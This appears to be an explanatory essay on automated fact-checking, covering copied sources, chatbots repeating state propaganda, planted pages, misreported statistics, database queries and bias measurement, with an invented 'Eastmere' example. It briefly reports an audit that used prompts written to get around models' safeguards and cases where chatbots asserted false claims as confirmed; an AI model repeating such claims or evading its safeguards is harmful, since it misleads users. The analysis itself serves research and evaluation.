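People trust a claim more when several outlets report it, which makes sense if the outlets checked it separately. Suppose each of three outlets gets a certain kind of story wrong one time in ten. All three will be wrong about one time in a thousand if they work independently, but one time in ten if two of them copy the first. A program that counts sources will rate the claim as equally well supported in both cases.

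*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a NewsGuard audit, describes a claim that spread on social media in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Posts alleged that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. The evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, which showed the route of a plane belonging to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline. Outlets including Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au, which NewsGuard scored 75 and 100 out of 100 respectively, ran the story.

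NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers in Flightradar24's records and found none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 confirmed this by email, and Cargolux published a denial. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X posted that "multiple credible reports" had confirmed the landing. The outlets were credible by the usual measures, but their reports apparently all depended on the same misread flight data.

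A checker could detect copying by looking for long identical passages or shared oddities, such as the same misspelled name or the same screenshot, which rarely occur by chance. It could also follow links and phrases such as "according to" from page to page, and use publication times to find the earliest version. It would then group the pages that share an origin, count each group once, and examine the original. For example, three websites reporting that burglaries in Eastmere rose 40% may all be relying on one police press release.

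The record of where a claim came from is often incomplete. A language model can rewrite an article so thoroughly that no shared wording remains, outlets don't always credit each other, and publishers change the times on their pages. Sources can also form a circle. For example, a local blogger might read in an AI summary that Eastmere's council has refused to reopen the police station, and repeat it without a link. If another AI summary then cites the blog, the blog and the summaries seem to confirm each other, although the council has only postponed its decision.

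Finding a claim's origin may not be enough, either. The cargo plane claim came from Flightradar24, a genuine source that people had misread. A program that stopped there would have accepted the claim, because only the flight records showed the mistake. Talbot and Olson argued that AI could not check suspicious data by contacting an airline or a tracking company, as a journalist would. Today's AI agents can send an email, but they may not get an answer before the summary appears.

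A claim's apparent source can also be forged. Huo describes Meta AI's answer to a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. A checker that looked up *Le Point*'s credibility would have found the real magazine's rating. To detect the forgery, it would have needed to look for the report on the magazine's own website.

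### The 2026 test of state propaganda

That question came from a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and its fact-checks of them. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also collected results from four search engines, three of which (Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo) regularly gave AI summaries.

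NPR asked three things about each AI answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenge the false assumption in a leading question?
- Did it accurately analyze the claim or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the correct conclusion?

An answer that passed all three was a "debunk", one that failed all three was a "complete fail", and anything else was "muddled". NPR judged only the main point of each answer.

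On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise of one leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

Overall, the summaries on search pages debunked most of the narratives, but at a lower rate than the chatbots. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's rate was between the two. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

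NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search links, this time counting an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search links, and the summaries failed more often. This comparison favors ordinary search, because a page of results passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the false claim, and a user might never click on that link.

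Google spokesperson Davis Thompson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is partly valid for the debunking rate, since a muddled answer may still explain well where a claim came from. In the *Le Point* case, Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped. The second objection is correct but doesn't undermine the test, which measured how the products handle propaganda, not how often people ask about it.

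The sources the AI tools cited do not fully explain the results. In most cases, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. Claude, however, cited such media more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative. Those sources may have contributed to the failures, or Claude may have found little else on those narratives.

All the questions were in English, and results may differ in other languages. Huo cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favorably when researchers asked in Chinese.

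### Why NewsGuard's 35% is not an earlier score on the same test

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of their answers on news topics in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. The rate rose partly because the tools had stopped declining to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most had been trained in 2024 to avoid many questions about news and politics, but a year later they answered every prompt. They had also gained access to the web, including its unreliable sites.

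The rate also varied from month to month, from 28% in June 2025 to 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. The products probably didn't change that much in a few weeks, so the choice of false claims probably had a large effect on the rate. A comparison of two Augusts is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

We can't tell whether chatbots have become better at rejecting falsehoods, though they may well have, by comparing the 35% in the 2025 audit with the quarter of chatbot answers that did not debunk the narratives in NPR's 2026 test. The 2025 audit also used malicious prompts, written to get around the models' safeguards, which NPR's test did not. It covered health and companies as well as politics, and included tools such as Perplexity and Inflection that NPR left out. The 35% counts answers containing false claims, while NPR's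 quarter also includes muddled answers.

### Planted pages on obscure subjects

A false page is most likely to reach an AI summary when the subject is obscure, because it may be the only result, with no news reports, official records or fact-checks to compete with it. Pro-Kremlin networks already publish articles in bulk, and at least one has used generative AI to produce more.

In a working paper that Huo describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This association doesn't prove that the mix of sources caused the errors, because subjects with few reliable sources may be harder for other reasons. A stronger test would be to plant harmless false pages about some randomly chosen obscure subjects and compare the tools' answers with their answers on similar subjects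 where no pages were planted.

In early 2024, AI search engines could invent an answer when there were no relevant pages. Aral and colleagues recount how researchers at the University of Washington asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which did not exist. Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently described it, with graphs and bogus references. Newer systems may be more careful, but a planted page would make such an answer harder to catch, because the link would open and the page would support the claim.

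Credibility scores offer little protection against newly created sites, which won't have one. A checker can look at the site's registration date, what else it publishes, and whether anyone in a position to know has reported the same thing. Suppose the only page about a plan to turn Eastmere's police station into a casino is on a month-old website, and the plan doesn't appear in the council's records. A program that only counts pages for and against the claim would find one for and none against, and might call the claim supported when the right verdict is "not enough evidence".

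Publishing accurate pages also helps. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims once the models have been trained on them. But new articles take time to reach the training data, so they do little against a page that someone has just planted.

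## Checking statistics

A figure can come from a reliable source, match the cited page exactly and still mislead. Every statistic depends on people's choices about what to count, which years to compare and which results to publish, and a one-line summary rarely has room to explain them. Numbers also tend to make a statement more believable whether or not it is true, which researchers call the numeric-truth effect. V, Anand and colleagues (2024) found in *QuanTemp* that 36% of the claims worth checking in a dataset of US presidential debates involved quantities.

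### Six questions to ask of any figure

A reader or a program can test a figure by checking what was counted, by whom, out of what total, and over what period, as well as what the figure is compared with and what is missing.

The Eastmere claim that burglaries "rose 40% last year" is accurate, and it passes a citation check because the cited page reports a rise from 10 to 14. But the police tables show 30 burglaries five years ago, so it would be just as true to say that burglaries have fallen by 53% in five years, which would leave the opposite impression. Checking whether the 40% figure is supported or accurate will not detect this kind of selective reporting.

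The five-year fall could be selective too. If one gang made the first year exceptionally bad, 30 is a poor starting point, and a fair summary would need to include the figures for the years in between.

The remaining questions could also change what the 40% means. If the number of homes in Eastmere also grew by 40% last year, the risk to each household stayed the same. The tables may include attempted break-ins while the cited page leaves them out, and police figures miss unreported burglaries. The numbers are also very small. If burglaries were independent events with a steady average of 12 a year, chance alone would put the yearly total outside the range of 9 to 15 about one year in three. Both 10 and 14 are inside that range, so the rise may be due to chance rather than the closure of a police station.

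Fact-checkers' verdicts often depend on one of these questions. *QuanTemp* includes a claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The $794 was correct for about 8 million households, but only 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in the income groups concerned faced any increase, so fact-checkers rated the claim false. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim that discretionary government spending rose over two years by "20-some percent" without the stimulus and by over 80% with it.

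Some claims are too vague to check. *CAAFC* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, discusses a statement about living standards by Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. Fact-checkers at Full Fact said it was unclear which period or measure he meant. Gemma, a small Google model, labeled the claim true anyway, because the evidence showed a fall in GDP per person. GDP per person is one reasonable measure of living standards, but the label assumed it was the one Starmer meant.

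Even a clear claim may not match the available data exactly. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), two automated fact-checks reached different verdicts on a claim that gave a figure of 52% for 2020. One accepted an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, along with World Bank and UN data, as close enough to support the claim. The other found no direct figure for 2020 and answered "not enough evidence". The paper counts the first verdict as correct. A two-year gap may be harmless for something that changes slowly, but it would be unacceptable for an inflation rate.

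### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

In a widely quoted study requested by the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The first two rows below come from the Times article, which the *Miami Herald* republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The third row is the product of the first two.

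| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Google's answers became more accurate but harder to verify. The improvement in accuracy can sound small when described as a rise of 6 percentage points, or large when described as a 40% drop in the error rate, from 15% to 9%.

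Oumi explains the method in a blog post, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test models. A program entered each question into Google, saved a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the linked passages. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, an unreleased version of Oumi's own verifier, judged whether the passages supported each claim.

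An overview counts as "correct" if its answer to the question is right, so one that gives the right date and then adds two false details still qualifies. "Fully supported" is much stricter, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole overview. When Oumi counted individual claims instead, it found support for 67% of them.

The Times article says the unsupported answers linked to websites that did not completely support them, but Oumi's test was narrower. Google's links often point to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi gave its verifier those passages, plus the page's title and address, rather than the full page. Oumi acknowledges that the overviews may draw on other parts of the page, so someone reading the full page might find support that the test missed. If Gemini 3 uses more of each page than Gemini 2 did, some of the increase from 37% to 56% could come from the test rather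 than from worse links.

The title of Oumi's post doesn't match its results, either. The post defines a "trustworthy" overview as one that is correct and fully supported, and 39% qualified in the second round. By that definition, 61% were untrustworthy, not 50%. The title may refer to the post's statement that about half of the overviews contained unsupported facts, but that is a different measure.

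The Times describes a Google overview that was wrong and badly sourced. It gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A verifier that found "1987" on the Wikipedia page could have passed the claim.

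### Google's objection

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google's first complaint was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. According to Oumi, Google prefers a version it built itself, with fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other.

If faulty reference answers accounted for three of the nine percentage points of error, a third of the supposed errors would disappear, though the claim that Google is right about nine times in ten would hardly change. Faulty answers are less likely to explain the improvement between October and February, because both rounds used the same questions.

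Adriance also complained, correctly, that the questions don't reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer in an initial screening. That should make the error rate higher than for ordinary searches. But OpenAI designed the questions for models without internet access, and many obscure facts are easy to find with a search engine. Real searches also include requests for medical advice or product comparisons, where an overview can go wrong in ways that a test with short factual answers won't measure. So it's unclear whether the true error rate is above or below 9%.

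A larger sample of the same kind of question wouldn't help, because with 4,326 answers the margin of error from chance is already less than one percentage point. Even if Oumi could assess only half of the searches, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

The Decoder also points out that the study did not compare the overviews with ordinary search results. Someone who looked up the Marley museum without an overview might have read the same Wikipedia page and reached the same wrong date. The 9% figure therefore can't show whether the overviews leave people better or worse informed than ordinary search does.

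### How many errors an hour?

According to the Times, Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, so an overview that is wrong about one time in ten means "tens of millions" of wrong answers every hour. The calculation is simple:

**errors per hour = searches per year × share that show an overview × error rate / 8,760**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 5 trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. The share of those searches that show an overview makes a large difference, but the Times article doesn't give it.

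| Share of searches with an overview | Basis for the share | Wrong answers per hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No adjustment | 51 million |
| 50% | An assumption in a TechRepublic article | 26 million |
| 13.7% | Trending queries in March and April 2026 | 7 million |

In the TechRepublic article *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (2026), Chandler estimates 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 616 million a day. Chandler states the 50% assumption, so a reader who doubts it can replace it. Xu and colleagues measured the share of queries that returned an overview at 13.7%. However, they studied trending topics, which are not typical of all searches.

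"Tens of millions" is therefore right if the share is 50% or 100%, but too high if it is 13.7%. Every row also uses Google's error rate on SimpleQA questions, and nobody has established that it gets real searches wrong as often. The result would be about 2.3 million an hour with a 3% error rate and the 13.7% share, and 57 million with a 20% error rate and the 50% share.

A checker that looked only for support would find "tens of millions" in a respected newspaper and accept the figure. A better checker would redo the multiplication and report a range, because it lacks the share of searches that show overviews.

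### How the numbers changed in retelling

Feedbagel, a website that condenses articles, made a much larger error. Its summary of Landymore's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* states that the 9% error rate "translates to roughly five trillion incorrect answers". Five trillion is the number of searches. Even if every search showed an overview, 9% would be 450 billion, so the summary's figure is too high by a factor of at least 11. Feedbagel's quotations from the article include "five trillion" but leave out what the number refers to. The page doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote the summary.

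Oumi's list of press coverage includes two very different headlines about the same study. Ars Technica's refers to "millions of lies per hour" and Times Now's to "Thousands Of Incorrect Answers Daily". Even the lowest estimate in the table comes to about 169 million a day, so "thousands" is too small by a factor of many thousands. "Lies" implies an intention to deceive, which Oumi did not test for.

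The 56% is also easy to distort. Chandler correctly applies it to accurate answers, but says these cited sources "which didn't actually support what they were asserting". That overstates the finding, because an overview could fail Oumi's test even if nine of its ten claims were supported. Shortening the finding to "the links are wrong 56% of the time" would add two more errors, since the 56% is a share of overviews, not links, and excludes incorrect answers.

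A retelling can also turn Google's complaint into an admission. Google alleged that the benchmark contained errors and that the study had holes, but it did not acknowledge flaws in its own product's results on that test. It does acknowledge, in the small print under each overview, that AI can make mistakes. A summary saying Google "acknowledged flaws" would use a word from the Times article but change who was criticizing what.

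A search for "56%" would find a match in every version, so a program has to store more than the number to catch these errors. It would record that the unit is an overview, that the total includes only correct answers, that the test date is February 2026 and that the failure is incomplete support. It can then compare each of these with the retelling.

### Two older figures

Statistics about AI products also go out of date quickly, and articles often repeat them without the date. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, found that eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of its queries. Newer models have since replaced products it tested, such as Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3.

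The 60% is also an error rate on one specific task. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The test is good evidence about whether those tools could credit a publisher properly. It doesn't show that AI search is wrong 60% of the time, because a tool that failed this test might still summarize the day's news correctly.

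The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. This was a sensible way to make sure the task was possible, but it meant that ordinary search could not fail. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much worse than ordinary search the AI tools would have done on excerpts chosen at random.

The EBU's 45% figure is also dated, because it is based on answers from May and June 2025. Çıtak's *EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news* (2026), published on the technology site Dataconomy on April 6, 2026, called the study "new research" when those answers were about ten months old. A reader could easily have taken the 45% as a rating of the assistants available that spring.

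Çıtak also writes that 45% of answers had a significant issue and that "among these, 31%" had serious sourcing problems. In the EBU's report, the 31% is a share of all answers. Taken literally, Çıtak's wording means 31% of 45%, or about 14% of all answers, which is less than half the rate the EBU reported. A program that only matched numbers would miss this error because both percentages are copied correctly.

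### What automated checkers manage

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) was the first large collection of real numerical claims for testing automated fact-checkers. It has 15,514 claims from 45 fact-checking organizations, and systems must label each one true, false or conflicting. The best system in the paper had a macro-F1 of 58.32 out of 100. In the 2025 edition of CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking contest, only one of ten teams working on English claims beat the strongest system from the paper, and the difference could have been due to chance.

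The 2026 contest changed the task. For each claim, the organizers supplied evidence and 20 lines of reasoning from GPT-4o mini (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). A system had to rank the lines of reasoning by how likely they were to lead to the right verdict, then use the best ones to reach its own verdict.

Sinha and Shrestha's *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that the main system from a Georgia Institute of Technology team had F1 scores of 88.77 for false English claims, 72.42 for true ones and only 12.74 for conflicting ones. Conflicting claims include half-truths, such as a correct figure with a misleading comparison, so the system was worst at the kind of problem in the Eastmere summary. Splitting claims into smaller parts lowered the overall score, perhaps because a half-truth can consist of parts that are each true.

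The team reports a macro-F1 of 58.98 for this system. Macro-F1 is the average of the three class scores above, but those average 57.98, so one of the four numbers must be wrong. The error is probably in a class score, since the paper's final ranking score is consistent with 58.98. If the reported average is wrong instead, the system did worse on verdicts than the team's simpler method, which scored 58.78. A few lines of code can find inconsistencies like this in any paper that publishes both the parts and the total.

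The contests used different test claims and rules, and many entrants used small models, so these scores don't show that three years passed without progress. Sinha and Shrestha's best system used a model with 7 billion parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what today's leading models could do. The weakness on half-truths is more informative, because V, Setty and colleagues reported the same difficulty with Spanish claims in 2025.

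### Numbers that can't be right

A model may notice that a statistic is impossible when it sees the number alone but miss this when it is comparing sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a made-up workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company retained. In one version, three sources put it at around 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%.

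That interval is far too narrow. For a proportion *p* measured in a random sample of *n* people, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

**1.96 × √(*p*(1 - *p*) / *n*)**

For a result of 49% among 2,400 customers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the confidence interval should run from roughly 47% to 51%. The analyst's interval is more than 60 times narrower.

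When Pradhan and Goley showed the models such a claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. In the discussion, the models mostly did not reject it. When added to a plausible description of the analyst's method, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one case called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and settled on 52% to 55%.

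The models spotted some impossible numbers more often than others. In a marketing example, the reported *p*-value was smaller than the test could produce, and the best model identified this flaw in only 23% of trials.

Telling the models to check the statistics helped some of them. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions make models skeptical of everything, including valid figures, but their results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the analyst) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure), the instruction reduced Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, and on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5's reliance on valid statistics fell slightly more than its reliance on impossible ones.

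The safer design is to test each figure separately before a model assesses the sources. Ordinary code can check that percentages add up, that a total matches its parts and that an interval is possible for the sample size. However, news articles often leave out the parts and sample sizes these tests need.

### Querying the data instead of reading about it

Many claims about crime, prices or health come from public datasets. It is better for a program to recalculate a figure from the data than to look for articles that mention it, because those articles may all repeat one error, as with the "five trillion incorrect answers".

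Language models can't check statistics just by reading the datasets, which are too large. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) uses 434 tables of official statistics from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The tables average 596,552 rows each. A model given only part of a table may miss the relevant row, and even with the whole table it may add up the numbers incorrectly.

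A query avoids both problems. It is a short instruction to a database, usually in a language called SQL. If Eastmere's police published one row for each crime, this query would count the burglaries in each year:

```
SELECT year, COUNT(*)
FROM crimes
WHERE town = 'Eastmere' AND type = 'burglary'
GROUP BY year;
```

The database goes through every row and counts exactly. An editor can read the query to see what was counted, and run it again to confirm the result. The model still has to write a correct query, but that is a much smaller task than reading a million rows.

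*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check claims against databases. Each claim came with a database of, on average, 4.6 million records in about 11 tables. As text, that would be about 110 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the largest models the team mentions can take in 1 to 2 million at a time. The models could run up to 20 queries before deciding whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't settle it.

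The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 30 models, more than half, were less than 55% accurate. This statistic needs checking like any other. Twenty-one of the models were open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the rest were mostly smaller, cheaper products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, GPT-5 mini, was 83% accurate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were both above 80%. No company's most capable model was tested. The 55% figure reflects what a newsroom might get from a small model on its own computer, while 83% is closer to what an inexpensive commercial model could do at the start of 2026.

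GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to 37% without access to the database, about the same as guessing randomly among three verdicts. So the good result came from the database queries rather than from memorized information.

The better models rarely made mistakes in the query language. Claude Haiku 4.5's queries ran successfully 99% of the time, and GPT-5 mini's 93% of the time. GPT-5 mini's failed queries were no more common among its wrong verdicts than among its right ones. More often, a model wrote a query that ran but retrieved the wrong data, or it drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

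Models also had trouble recognizing when the data couldn't settle a claim. For example, the crime database did not record who was a tourist, so it could not be used to check the claim that crimes in Chicago's Central district disproportionately involve tourists. GPT-5 mini recognized 78% of the claims that couldn't be settled and gave a firm verdict on the others. Conversely, many of the small open models answered "not enough information" for claims that the data did settle.

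A checking system should show its queries with its verdict so that a person can catch such mistakes. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system of several AI agents that finds the relevant databases by itself and gives concrete evidence for each verdict. The system was 94.3% accurate on TabFact, an older test with claims about small Wikipedia tables. Each claim in TabFact comes with the right table, which removes one of the hardest parts of checking a real statistic.

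### Choosing the right comparison

A query returns only the data it specifies. If a program turns "burglaries rose 40% last year" into a query for last year and the year before, the database returns 10 burglaries for the earlier year and 14 for last year, and the program confirms the claim. The query above also returns the year with 30 burglaries, but only because the person who wrote it wanted to see every year.

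Theologitis and colleagues use a statement by President Trump from August 2025 to show why databases matter. He said that Washington, D.C., had 41 homicides per 100,000 residents and that he knew of no city with a higher rate. They write that this claim can be checked against one file of crime records from the city's police. The file can supply the number of homicides, but calculating the rate also requires a population figure, and ranking it requires comparable rates for other cities. Someone has to decide which cities to include, whether to count the wider metropolitan area, and which year to use for places that publish their data late.

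*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) tests how systems make decisions like these. It contains 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organizations and 400 time series (records of one quantity over time) from the website Our World in Data. To check a claim, a system must choose the relevant series, countries and years before it gives a verdict, and choosing different years often changes the verdict.

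Checking a claim that Boris Johnson made in 2021, when he was Britain's prime minister, required data on emissions and economic growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly started in 1990, a common baseline for climate claims, but stopped in 2019 and concluded that the data supported him. The fact-checkers reached a different conclusion because they included 2020, when the pandemic drastically changed the figures, and they objected that Johnson was relying on outdated numbers.

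Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 63.6% of the test claims, and GPT-5.2 on 62.9%. About 54% of the claims in the dataset were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored only about 10 points lower.

The models did much worse at choosing the data. Strong and Vlachos score each claim by multiplying the F1 for choosing the right series by the overlap between the system's years and the annotators' years. The overlap is the number of years in both selections divided by the number in either. Suppose the annotators wanted six years of Eastmere burglaries and a system chose the right table but only the last two years. Its score would be 1 × 2/6, or 33 out of 100.

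Gemini averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 26. These averages are low partly because the score multiplies two fractions. A system that got each part about half right would score roughly the same. The annotators also had an advantage over the models, because they chose the series and years after reading the claim's professional fact-check, which the models could not see. Some of the models' choices may have been reasonable but different from the fact-checker's.

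The models in the test also had to read the data as text instead of querying it. The series Gemini first selected fit within a million tokens for only 31% of claims, so it had to narrow them down before reaching a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, selected more data than it could read for 42.5% of the claims. A system that queried a database would avoid that problem, but it would still have to decide where a trend begins.

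Software could make that decision less arbitrary by calculating the change from every available starting year and warning the editor when the choice of year determines whether the figure rose or fell. For Eastmere, it would report a 40% rise from the previous year and a 53% fall from five years ago. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) suggests a similar aid that would display the excluded data points beside the selected ones when a checker suspects a claim of cherry-picking.

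Such a tool would raise many false alarms if it flagged every series that changed direction, since most do at some point. A sudden rise after a long fall may be the real news, especially if something happened last year to cause it. The editor could settle the Eastmere case with one extra clause, writing that burglaries rose from 10 to 14 last year but remain well below the 30 recorded five years ago.

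## Checking for bias and omission

Restoring the older burglary figure makes the Eastmere summary fairer, but a summary can mislead even when its numbers are correct and fairly presented. People use "bias" for at least four different faults, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of bias | Example | Automated test | What the test needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Writing that the council "stonewalled" residents | A classifier that scores each sentence | Sentences that people have labeled, or a definition of bias |
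| Choice of facts | Leaving out the council's reasons | A comparison with a pool of facts from many reports | A list of the relevant facts |
| Choice of sources and voices | Quoting residents but not the police | A count of the people and sites that the summary quotes or cites | Knowledge of who else could have spoken, and for whom |
| Unequal treatment | Calling one party's promise "uncosted" but not its rival's | Paired prompts that swap the parties | Two cases that really are comparable |

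Simply asking readers whether a text is biased doesn't work well. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British poll in which 22% of people thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing slant and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing slant and 14% a right-wing one.

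### Loaded wording

Menzner and Leidner look for bias techniques in individual sentences instead of placing a text on a left-right scale. They collected 26,464 sentences from newsroom collections, user submissions and their own browsing, and sorted the techniques they found into 38 types of bias in six families. Each type has a definition, real examples and advice on how to recognize it. An editor can check whether a sentence uses a particular technique without agreeing with anyone's politics, and the types also apply in countries where "left" and "right" mean something different. Their estimates of each type's frequency are rougher because they are based on a sample of 155 sentences, or about four per type.

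A sentence classifier learns to detect bias from sentences that people have labeled as biased or neutral, while a large language model can classify sentences using a written definition. In both cases, the result depends on what the people who labeled the sentences or wrote the definition meant by bias.

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, measured how much bias ratings depend on the definition of bias. They had 354 people in the US rate 300 news articles, six per person, on a six-point scale for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For linguistic bias, some participants read a definition about slanted word choice, others one about grammar that obscures who did what, and others one about demeaning labels. The average ratings for the same articles were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97 respectively, though all three definitions were labeled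 "linguistic bias". Making a definition longer without changing the kind of bias it described had little effect.

Changing the definition of bias affected language models' scores more than people's. For linguistic bias, the largest gap between scores under two definitions was about 0.8 points for people and 1.08 to 1.47 points for the four models. For gender bias, the gap was about 0.3 points for people and 0.96 for GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence barely changed, so a user would have had no warning that another definition would produce a different score.

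People who had read the same definition also disagreed, by an average of 1.36 points across the four kinds of bias. For a single article, changing the rater could therefore matter more than changing the definition. Averaging many ratings cancels out much of the disagreement between raters but not the effect of the definition, so the definition matters most when comparing whole outlets or products. Agreement between two models isn't much reassurance either, because scores from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51.

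Wessel and colleagues recommend using at least two definitions of bias and reporting how far the results differ. They also advise against using their data to train tools that label outlets or journalists as biased. The choice of definition affected results most for articles in the middle of the scale, where an editor would most want help.

A classifier that ignores quotation marks will also mark a summary as biased for quoting someone else's loaded language, such as "savage pay cuts", a phrase the union leader used in the BBC's article on the Birmingham strike.

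### Which facts a summary keeps

A classifier that reads one sentence at a time can't notice a fact that is missing from the whole text. To find omissions, a checker needs a pool of facts that the summary could have included. Suppose the three linked pages and the police tables contain these eight facts about whether Eastmere should reopen its police station:

| Fact | Where it appears | Favors | In the summary? |
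|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries rose from 10 to 14 last year | Page 1 | Reopening | Yes |
| One resident blames the closure | Page 2 | Reopening | Yes, but overstated |
| Police have taken longer to arrive since the closure | Page 2 | Reopening | No |
| Another resident blames broken street lights | Page 2 | Keeping it closed | No |
| Reopening would take a tenth of the council's budget | Page 3 | Keeping it closed | No |
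| Eastmere had 30 burglaries five years ago | Police tables | Keeping it closed | No |
| Burglaries rose as fast in a nearby town that kept its station | Police tables | Keeping it closed | No |
| The council postponed its decision to March | Page 3 | Neither | No, contradicted |

The calculation for each side is simple:

**coverage = facts on the list that the summary keeps / all facts on the list**

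The summary keeps two of the three facts that favor reopening (67%) and none of the four against it. This gap suggests a slant. Low coverage alone is not a fault, because a three-sentence summary has to leave most things out.

Now suppose a campaigner for reopening builds the list, also using only true facts. She keeps the first three facts and adds three more from the same pages: 900 people signed a petition, the building is in good repair, and nobody consulted residents before the closure. Against reopening, she lists the 30 burglaries and replaces the postponement with the fact that the council has not agreed to reopen the station, which the summary does convey. The summary now covers two of six facts for reopening (33%) and one of two against (50%), so it seems to lean slightly toward the council.

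One remedy is to count only the facts that both list-makers chose. Here that leaves four facts, and the summary covers 67% of those for reopening and 0% of those against it. But the 0% is now based on a single fact, the 30 burglaries.

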